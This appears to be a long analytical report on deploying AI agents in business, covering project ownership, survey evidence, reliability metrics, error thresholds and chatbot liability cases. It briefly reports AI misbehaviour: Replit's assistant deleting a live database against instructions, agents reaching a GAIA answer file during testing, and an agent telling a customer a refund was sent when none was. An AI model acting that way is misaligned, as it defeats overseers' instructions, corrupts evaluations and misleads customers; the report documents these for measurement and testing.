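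The owner should be somebody whose budget gains if the agent works. An innovation team can pay for a pilot, but it usually doesn't employ the clerks, so the savings don't go to its budget. Challapally and colleagues found that successful buyers let managers with their own budgets pick the problems, vet the tools and lead the rollout, and judged the tools by operational results. Asking the sponsor to promise funding if the agent meets every target also tests the sponsor's interest. If the head of customer service refuses, the retailer finds out before spending anything on the pilot.

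In a Fortune commentary (2025), a director of the Project Management Institute recommends agreeing on the problem and the expected return with everyone involved at the outset. This is sensible but incomplete, because people can agree on an expected return without agreeing on what to do if it doesn't appear. A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold and a date, and it is easiest to set before anyone's reputation is tied to the result.

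### How often unclear goals end projects

The most recent evidence that companies skip this work comes from firms that sell remedies. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), published in November, gave "unclear business value" as the reason companies abandoned these projects. SnapLogic sells a platform for building agents and connecting them to company systems. The next day, Hale's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (2026) reported in TechRadar that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, apparently citing the same survey.

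The change of wording matters because a project with precise goals can still have unclear business value, if the pilot was too small or the results were mixed. Some managers may also say the value was unclear when they mean it was low. Only failing to say what the project was for is plainly a failure to plan, so the 54% is better read as an upper limit on the share of companies that had that problem.

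The figure also counts companies rather than projects. In the same survey, 85% said they were prepared to scale agents. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 39% had abandoned a project because its value was unclear and still said they were ready to scale agents. They may have learned from the experience, or they may judge readiness by their software rather than by their ability to tell good projects from bad ones.

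Another seller of integration software reached nearly the opposite conclusion six months earlier. Jitterbit (2026) wrote that businesses now have a clear strategy and clear goals, and its *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reported that 78% of AI projects deliver real business value. Jitterbit blamed security concerns for holding back expansion. The two companies' figures are easier to reconcile than their diagnoses. If a company runs three independent projects and each has a 78% chance of delivering value, there is a 53% chance that at least one will not. Most companies could therefore have abandoned a project even if most projects succeed.

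Other surveys suggest that some projects begin without a problem to solve. Orgvue (2026), which sells software for planning organisational structure, surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision-makers. It found that 57% of leaders had deployed AI because their competitors had, and 32% said they still did not understand how to make it work. It also found that 43% of organisations had AI projects stuck in pilot. Copying a competitor gives a company no target of its own, though it can be reasonable if the competitor has found something that works.

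Unclear goals are one of several reasons pilots stall. RTInsights' *Studies Find Scaling Enterprise AI Proves Challenging* cites a Gartner forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. In a Gartner survey, 38% of IT infrastructure leaders who had suffered setbacks blamed persistent skill gaps. This evidence suggests that unclear value is a common reason for abandoning projects, but doesn't show that it is the most common.

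### Budgets favour results that are easy to show

Demanding measurable results can also lead companies to choose the wrong projects. Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 of generative AI spending among their company's functions. The report gives the share for sales and marketing as about 70% in one passage and about 50% in others. In places, it also wrongly describes these hypothetical allocations as budgets. Manufacturers and healthcare providers typically gave sales and marketing very little.

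Challapally and colleagues attribute the preference to how easily managers can show results. The number of product demonstrations or the time it takes to answer an email is easy to report to the board. Benefits in legal, procurement and finance departments, such as fewer compliance violations or a faster close of the monthly accounts, are harder to present. A vice president of procurement at a pharmaceutical company told them that a tool might get scientists their equipment faster, but that the benefit was too far removed from profit to justify to the chief executive.

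Yet some of the largest savings they documented came from these less visible functions. Companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, and one financial example saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks. The best results in sales and marketing included 40% faster assessment of potential customers and a 10% improvement in customer retention. These are selected successes, so they do not show which function has the higher average return. But ending a contract removes an invoice, so the saving is easy to find in the accounts. Faster assessment of potential customers is easy to count, but it earns nothing if they don't buy.

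Companies may still be right to spend much of the money on sales and marketing. In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents most often reported revenue gains from AI in marketing and sales, and most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. A company seeking growth could sensibly choose a different pilot from one seeking savings.

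Outsourced work has an advantage as a first pilot because the supplier's invoice already provides a baseline for cost. Work inside the company needs another baseline. For example, the procurement department could measure the days between a scientist's request and the delivery of the equipment, and agree with the laboratory beforehand what a day is worth. Channel Dive reports that technology leaders feel more pressure to justify projects with data, and that most expect only projects that pay back to survive 2026. Without measures like the procurement department's, that pressure will favour projects that already have figures.

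### Why saved time may not reach the accounts

Even a well-measured gain for individual workers may not become a gain for the company. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% reported higher personal productivity, while 37% saw any effect on profit. Workers' overestimates may explain part of this gap, but the refund example shows how it could arise even if every worker were right.

Each of the retailer's clerks handles about 38 requests a day and saves two minutes on each, or 76 minutes in total. Because those minutes are scattered between requests, a clerk can't do much with them except work less hurriedly. That may improve the job and even the decisions, but it doesn't reduce the wage bill. To realize the saving, a manager has to give ten clerks the work of twelve and find something else for the other two to do.

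The next step in the process may then become the bottleneck. Suppose the warehouse must inspect returned goods before the retailer pays, and can inspect 400 items a day. If the agent lets clerks decide 480 requests a day instead of 400, the extra 80 wait in a queue and customers get their money no sooner. And if a refund takes five days from first message to payment, the customer won't notice two minutes saved at the clerk's desk. Saving one worker time can also create work for another, who may have to read a quickly written report that is longer than it needs to be. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and staff without managerial duties reported at least one strain from using AI, such as mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

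Saved hours should be most visible in payroll, but payroll has changed less than companies expected. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, while two-thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% had expected reductions. Companies can benefit without dismissing anyone if they handle more business with the same staff, cut overtime or stop paying an outside supplier. But someone has to decide to make one of these changes, and when a pilot measures only minutes saved, no one is responsible for that decision.

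Companies have to pay for AI immediately, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of it. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months. A company can therefore have more productive workers and lower profits for a while.

The gap does not prove that most projects are worthless, because respondents who saw no effect on company-wide profit still reported financial gains within particular functions. If the retailer's annual profit is $20 million, a $50,000 saving on refunds is 0.25% of it, which an executive answering a survey would probably not notice.

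### Whether redesigning the work causes the profit

If the rest of the process cancels out the gain, the natural remedy is to redesign the workflow by changing who does which steps, and in what order, rather than adding AI to one of them. For example, the retailer might let the warehouse skip inspecting cheap items so that faster decisions lead to faster refunds.

McKinsey's results seem to support this strongly. Among the 6% of respondents in its highest category, whom Tinkoff and colleagues call "high performers", nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. There were only 92 high performers, against 1,429 others, which gives the three-quarters figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is far too little to explain the difference, so the small number is not the main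 weakness.

Workflow redesign is much more common among McKinsey's high performers than among other companies, but most companies that redesign are not high performers. About 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned their workflows, so only around 16% of those that redesigned were high performers. Among those that had not, the figure was about 2%.

It is also unclear whether the redesign or the profit came first. A company that earns a lot from AI has money and confidence for a larger reorganisation. Good management could also produce both. High performers were more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, and twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and a defined process for measuring AI's impact. A company that doesn't track returns will also struggle to attribute 5% of its profit to AI, which it must do to count as a high performer.

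The same person also gave both answers. An executive who believes that AI has transformed the company is likely to credit AI for profits and to call the workflow changes fundamental. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey argues that the high performers' advantage "cannot be reduced to budget". That may be true, but the published percentages do not compare companies with similar budgets.

Other firms also recommend redesigning processes. According to ITPro, Accenture found in April 2026 that process changes were lagging behind the use of AI. Computer Weekly's *Enterprises that succeed in agentic AI start by ‘reimagining’ business process* (2026) reports that a study by Pega, which sells workflow software, reached a conclusion close to McKinsey's. All three firms sell help with redesign, and two more surveys with the same weakness would not settle whether redesign causes better results. The bottleneck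 argument is a better reason to believe that redesign helps, though it doesn't show how much.

A field experiment could measure the effect directly. A retailer with forty similar refund teams could randomly assign ten to each of four conditions: the old process, the old process with the agent, a redesigned process without the agent, and a redesigned process with it. Random assignment would prevent the richest or best-managed teams from choosing the redesign. The retailer could then compare costs per request, and the teams' budgets a year later, instead of relying on anyone's impression of the gain.

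A company is most likely to leave out the teams with a redesigned process and no agent, but their results could change its decision. Suppose a request costs $6 under the old process, $5.50 with the agent alone, $5 with the redesign alone and $4 with both. A company that compared only the first and last figures would credit the agent with saving $2 per request. But half of that saving came from the redesign, and maintaining the agent would cost $1 per request, which would cancel the other half.

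## Measuring whether the system behaves correctly every time

A pilot with a sound baseline gives the retailer an average error rate, but two agents with the same average can behave differently. One might mishandle every request involving a gift card and get everything else right. The other might approve a customer's refund in the morning and refuse an identical request in the afternoon. *Reliability* is correct behaviour that repeats across runs, wordings and conditions. A company that measures only average success can't distinguish between these two agents.

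### Why one good run is weak evidence

A demonstration usually consists of a few requests that somebody has chosen and perhaps rehearsed. An agent that succeeds half the time will handle a single request correctly in half of demonstrations, and three independent requests in a row in one out of eight. If the presenter tries a request five times beforehand and shows a recording of the best attempt, the recording will show a success 97% of the time.

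Long tasks are even harder to judge by watching. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to handle a refund, from reading the message to issuing the payment, and must get every step right. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it handles about 90% of requests correctly (0.99^10). An agent that gets 95% of steps right handles only about 60%. Someone who watched twenty steps of each agent would most likely see no more than one mistake from either, even though the weaker agent fails on about four times as many requests. To handle 99% of requests correctly, an agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

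### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs of the same task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

| Success on one run | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Success in all eight (pass^8) |
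|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Pass@k is a fair measure when somebody can easily check the results and keep the best one. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, test each, and keep one that passes. The retailer can't pay eight refunds and take back the wrong ones, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. But a customer sends each request only once, and an agent with a 90% success rate still decides 90% of requests correctly. Its pass^8 of 43% is the chance that eight customers with the same request would all get the right answer.

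An agent's success rate can be much lower across repeated trials than on a single run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites results from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in which agents could succeed on 60% of single runs but only 25% of the time across repeated trials.

### When errors are not independent

The formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success, but real requests differ in difficulty. An agent that averages 90% might have a 90% chance on every request, which gives a pass^8 of 43%. If it instead always succeeds on nine requests out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%, because repeating a request never changes the result. Most agents fall somewhere in between, so a company has to run the same requests repeatedly to find out how consistent its agent is.

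Many failures repeat. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models from late 2025 and earlier 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. The best model failed about 40% of them, and the failures followed patterns. When a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", three models searched for that exact name. The database listed the brand as "VortexLabs", so the searches found nothing and the models reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Running the request again would probably produce the same mistake. Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells test environments of this kind. Newer models would fail less often, but the pattern of failures matters more here than the rate.

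Errors can also cluster within a run. If an agent misreads one customer in a hundred and then gets all ten steps wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. Multiplying the ten success rates would have predicted about 90%. Clustering across requests is more dangerous. If the order database returns stale records for an hour, the agent may make hundreds of wrong decisions in that time, and a second agent that checks them against the same records will approve them.

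An agent that corrects itself can also do much better than the multiplication suggests. If it makes a mistake at 5% of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five, only 1% of steps end up wrong, and its success rate over ten steps rises from 60% to 90%. In the simulated shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for the graphics cards by product name after its first search found nothing. An empty result is a visible sign of trouble, but a refund of $84 instead of $48 looks like any other payment, so nobody notices it until the money has gone.

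More self-checking doesn't always help. Gupta compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with one that also reflects on its failures. When Gupta injected faults into the agents' tools, the simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment used only 20 tasks and older models. Still, the result gives companies no reason to assume that adding reflection will make an agent better at recovering from faults.

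### Twelve measures of reliability

At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure these properties separately from average success. They took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must show that a system behaves repeatably and fails within limits. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, which would apply to the refund agent as follows:

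| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of one request succeed or fail together |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of steps |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those steps in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether the runs cost about the same in money, time and calls to other software |
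| Robustness | Faults | How much success falls when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | How much success falls when date formats or field names change |
| Robustness | Wording | How much success falls when customers phrase a request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether decisions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on right decisions than on wrong ones |
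| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result, which reflects both calibration and discrimination |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of requests handled without breaking a rule, such as checking the customer's identity |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is the ability to assign higher confidence to right decisions than to wrong ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every decision has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for choosing which decisions a clerk should check.

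The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1%.

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of its task scores, where each task scores (2p − 1)² and p is the share of runs that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in two. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the task scores 0.2², or 0.04. Four successes out of five would score 0.36, and five would score 1.

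Five failures out of five would also score 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs, not success. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the least accurate of the 15 models succeeds on only 17% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten other models. A company should therefore always read this score alongside the success rate.

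### How the researchers tested the models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. In the second, taken from τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

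Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where they could, the researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Results can still vary at that setting because of tiny rounding differences and the load on the provider's computers. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those in real messages. In separate runs, they changed the format of dates and field names, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a time-out. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

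The fault test was milder than it sounds. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing program gives each faulty call up to three chances to recover before returning an error. If the program worked that way, the agent had to deal with errors on only about 2% of calls.

### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are easier to do consistently because they allow fewer courses of action, though they acknowledge that other differences between the tests could explain the difference.

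Agents often failed to repeat their own successes. The most consistent model on Princeton's leaderboard has an outcome consistency of 0.87. Over five runs per task, that score means the outcome varied on roughly 14% to 20% of its tasks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

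The agents coped well with faults and changed formats, though they may have encountered few faults. Rewording requests hurt their performance more. The leaderboard's top-ranked model scores 0.84 for wording, which means it loses about one in six of its successes when users phrase the request differently. In the smaller experiment, Gupta also found that rewording and added distractions cut success from 96.9% to 88.1%.

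Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did. They have improved less at recognising which tasks they will get wrong, and on GAIA some recent models became worse at it. Discrimination scores measure this ability, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate model on the leaderboard succeeds on 80% of tasks but scores only 0.54, so its confidence would hardly help a clerk decide what to check.

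Rule violations became much rarer in recent models, and serious ones were uncommon. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the mistake the retailer most needs to avoid.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. From the bottom of the leaderboard to the top, accuracy rises from 17% to 75% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rises less, but it starts much closer to its maximum. Accuracy closes 70% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability closes 58%, so the lag is modest. The results for individual metrics, such as wording and discrimination, are more useful to a company than the combined score.

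Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one surrounding program, or *scaffold*, for each. A different scaffold could change the results. They also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of well-known failures, such as when the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. That is plausible, but they did not test the systems involved.

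### Whether better models will solve the problem

A company might wait for better models instead of measuring all this. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability might need no separate attention if models keep getting more accurate. A model that is always right is also always consistent, and it can be fully confident without ever being mistaken.

They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ in how predictably they fail. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, a company can fix those failures or give the tasks to people, but it doesn't know where to look when the model fails on different tasks each time.

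The leaderboard gives the objection some support, since the four most accurate models also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The point about harder tests also matters less to a company than to a researcher, because the retailer's refund policy doesn't get harder each time a better model comes out. An agent may therefore approach perfect accuracy on refunds long before it does on GAIA.

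Even when an agent is highly accurate, it matters whether its failures can be identified. A retailer's agent that handles 100,000 requests a year and is right 99.9% of the time makes 100 wrong decisions. If they all involve orders paid for with two cards, the retailer can send those orders to a clerk, but if they are scattered at random, someone would have to check every decision to catch them.

The Princeton tracker has no results for the newest models, GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable, which may behave differently from the models it tested. Its latest additions are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of 2026. Princeton reports that these were noticeably more accurate than earlier models but did not improve as much in reliability, and that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The findings are therefore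 a better guide to what a company should test than to how a current model will perform.

### How often current models guess

More recent figures cover one kind of unreliable behaviour, guessing instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The company argued that most tests encourage guessing because they penalise a wrong answer no more than declining to answer. AA-Omniscience deducts points only for wrong answers.

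The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the setting that allows the most computation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% as the lowest rate, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Leading models released within weeks of each other differ greatly in what they do when they lack an answer.

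A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not 59% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up around 57% of the questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer most of the time. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the leading models. A company should look at the share of all questions a model answers wrongly alongside the share it answers correctly.

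How often models guess can change quickly between versions. On the previous edition of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in guessing from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy, so the later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that guessing increased again.

The test measures what models recall, while a refund agent looks up orders and policies. The tendency still matters when a search returns nothing or the policy doesn't cover the case. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, with no sign of uncertainty, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to honour the promise, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

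### Building a repeated test for the refund agent

Published scores can't show how the retailer's own agent will treat its customers, so the retailer needs a test made from its own requests that it can run many times. It could start with 200 past requests, including plenty of the awkward ones that a cleaned sample leaves out. Awkward cases would then be more common than in real life, so the retailer should weight the results to match its normal mix of requests before estimating an overall error rate.

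Two experienced clerks should decide each request separately, and the manager who owns the returns policy should settle their disagreements. This helps prevent errors in the answer key like those in 24 of τ-bench's airline tasks. When the Princeton team compared the full set of tasks with the cleaned one, it found that the errors had made agents look overconfident, because the test marked some of their correct work as wrong. The clerks' disagreements may also reveal that the policy is ambiguous.

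The agent must not be able to find the test answers. In an audit, Princeton found that agents working on GAIA could reach a file containing the correct answers and sometimes went straight to websites that published them. The retailer should store its answer key where the agent has no access, and remove any later messages that reveal how a clerk decided the original request. It should also hide some requests from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to pass the test.

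Each run should start from a fresh copy of the order records, with a simulated payment service. Afterwards, a program should compare the final records with the correct result, including the amount and the order it was paid against. The agent's closing message isn't enough, because it may tell the customer that a refund is on its way when no payment was made. The retailer can then vary the conditions:

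| Test | What the retailer changes | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeats | Nothing, with five runs of each request | Decisions that differ between runs, or the same wrong decision every time |
| Wording | Five versions of each message, with typos, slang and details in a different order | Decisions that depend on how the customer writes |
| Faults | The order search times out, or the payment service makes a payment and then returns an error | Giving up, inventing order details, or paying twice |
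| Formats | New date formats and field names in the order records | Misread dates and amounts |
| Missing facts | Order numbers that don't exist, and cases the policy doesn't cover | Guesses where the agent should ask the customer or pass the request to a clerk |

A clerk should read the reworded messages to check that they still mean the same thing. If "I never opened it" becomes "I barely used it", a different decision may be correct. The retailer should also count violations of firm rules separately from ordinary mistakes. Such violations might include refunding more than the customer paid, or skipping the identity check even when the customer turns out to be genuine.

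Running 200 requests five times in each of the first four tests takes 4,000 runs, which cost $2,000 at the agent's price of $0.50 per run. Having two clerks decide every request costs another $2,400 at $6 per decision. Preparing the simulated systems would probably cost more than either, but the retailer can reuse them.

Suppose that in the plain repeats, the agent gets 180 requests right in all five runs, eight wrong in all five, and 12 right in three of the five. Its average success is 93.6%, its pass^5 is 90% and its outcome consistency is 0.94. The list of failures is more useful than any of these numbers. The eight requests that always fail account for 40 of the 64 wrong decisions, and they may share a cause that a developer can fix, such as a policy page the agent never opens. The 12 mixed requests need a different remedy. The retailer might replace a vague instruction with an exact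 rule, or have ordinary software calculate the refund.

Because this test runs each request five times, it measures the overall error rate less precisely than 1,000 different cases would. The number of cases the retailer needs depends on the error rate it will accept. It can judge the system's consistency more fairly if it also gives some of the requests to several clerks, because people applying the same policy don't always agree either.

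The retailer should repeat the whole test whenever the model, the instructions or the connected software changes, and compare the results request by request. A new model could raise average success from 93.6% to 95% and still refuse six refunds that the old one always paid.

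## Deciding how reliable is reliable enough

An agent that gets 5% of refund requests wrong may still be worth using, even if the retailer's clerks get only 2% wrong. That depends on the *reliability threshold*, the highest error rate the firm will accept from a system doing a given task. If a firm never agrees on a threshold, each reviewer applies their own standard, and a cautious reviewer can always ask for a lower error rate, so the project remains a pilot even though no one has rejected it.

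### A threshold based on costs

Suppose the agent decides refunds and nobody reviews its decisions. Let *h* be the clerks' error rate, *e* the agent's error rate, *L* the average loss from a wrong decision, and *s* the amount the retailer saves on each request by using the agent instead of a clerk. The agent saves s per request but adds (e − h) × L in expected losses from mistakes. The retailer gains if the saving is larger than the added losses, which means:

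e < h + s/L

The clerks get 2% of requests wrong. They cost $6 per request and the agent costs $0.50, so s is $5.50. The threshold then depends on how much a mistake costs:

| Average loss per error | s/L | Threshold (h + s/L) | Wrong decisions a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 11% | 13% | 13,000 |
| $500 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3,100 |
| $5,000 | 0.11% | 2.1% | About 2,100 |

In the first row, where the agent's error rate is 13%, the agent and the clerks each cost $700,000 a year. The agent costs $50,000 in fees and $650,000 in mistakes, while the clerks cost $600,000 in wages and $100,000 in mistakes.

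As mistakes become more expensive, s/L shrinks and the threshold falls towards the clerks' error rate. A firm can accept a fairly error-prone system if mistakes are cheap, but needs one almost as accurate as its staff if they are expensive. By this formula, an agent that costs less than a clerk never has to be more accurate than the clerk.

The saving should be net of every cost of running the agent. If maintenance and monitoring cost $1 per request, s falls to $4.50 and the thresholds become 11%, 2.9% and 2.09%. The loss per error is harder to estimate. A refund paid by mistake costs the retailer the price of the goods, while a refund wrongly refused saves it money until the customer complains or shops elsewhere. A retailer that counts only the losses in its own accounts will set the threshold too high, and its customers will bear the losses it leaves out. At the 13% threshold, the retailer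 would make the wrong decision on 11,000 more requests a year than it does now.

Under the formula, an agent can also meet the threshold by making cheaper mistakes. An agent with a 10% error rate fails if the average mistake costs $500 but passes if it costs $50. The retailer might limit the cost by letting the agent handle only small refunds and using ordinary software to block any payment above a fixed limit.

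### Repeated errors and rare disasters

The formula assumes that an agent's mistakes cost as much on average as a clerk's, and that only the average matters. Companies have reasons to doubt both, and those reasons can justify a stricter threshold.

Twelve clerks rarely all misunderstand a rule in the same way, but an agent can apply one misunderstanding to every request. Suppose the retailer changes its gift card policy, which affects 3% of requests, and takes four weeks to notice a misreading. A single clerk who misread the policy would have made about 19 wrong decisions by then, and the agent about 230. Customers may also find the mistake first. If a certain phrase always produces a refund, somebody will post it online, and the error rate from the pilot will no longer apply. Once the error is noticed, one correction fixes the agent everywhere, whereas a manager has to retrain clerks individually,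 so most of the harm from the agent's repeated mistake occurs before anyone notices it.

Rare disasters are easy to miss in a pilot. Suppose every mistake by a clerk costs $50, as do 999 of every 1,000 mistakes by the agent. The remaining one costs $100,000, perhaps because the agent refunds the same orders repeatedly for a whole weekend. The agent's average mistake then costs about $150. The retailer saves $5.50 per request by using the agent, and also avoids the $1 per request that clerks' mistakes cost, so it breaks even when the agent's mistakes cost $6.50 per request. That happens at an error rate of $6.50/$150, or 4.3%.

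A pilot would probably not reveal the rare, expensive mistakes. If the agent made six mistakes in 300 requests, there is a 99.4% chance that none would be the expensive kind, so the retailer would estimate the loss at $50 per mistake and set its maximum error rate at 13%. An agent with a 10% error rate would then pass and make about 10,000 mistakes a year. Around ten of those would be the expensive kind, costing $1 million in total.

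In medicine, a single error rate can be misleading even when every case is recorded. If 10 out of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a program that calls every scan healthy is wrong only 1% of the time, yet it misses every tumour. A hospital needs one limit for missed tumours and another for false alarms. The retailer could likewise set separate limits for refunds it wrongly pays and refunds it wrongly refuses.

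### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A mistake can also make a company legally liable, which adds to the loss per error. A well-known example is the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling.

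Moffatt bought two tickets for just over C$1,600 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada didn't pay. In February 2023 one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ended the dispute with its small-claims decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

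Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

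The case is weaker support for holding AI to a higher standard than it may seem. The tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, the same test it would have applied to an ordinary web page. It didn't say how much testing would have been enough. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision doesn't establish that a language model was involved. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

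Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's wrong answer. The airline might have been just as liable if an employee had given the same answer by telephone, but customers often have no proof of what they were told on a call. A chatbot may also give the same answer to everyone who asks. If 1,000 travellers had relied on it and each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about C$650,000.

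A more recent ruling deals with people who never used the AI system. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that a summary had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the summaries use their own words and contain claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court banned Google from repeating the claims about two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

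Google's defence resembled Air Canada's. It maintained that "people can dig deeper and verify", an argument the court had already rejected, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Google was set to appeal as of June, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). The ruling also concerns a search engine's statements about other businesses, so it doesn't directly settle what a retailer owes its own customers.

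Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The starting point was low because few companies used generative AI in 2021. The same report found significant gaps in what standard insurance policies cover, so a company may have to pay for a rare disaster itself.

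Bad publicity can harm a company more than the damages it pays. The Washington Post covered the Air Canada decision within four days, although the sum at stake was less than the price of many airline tickets. A company can't easily quantify that harm, so managers may ask for an error rate close to zero.

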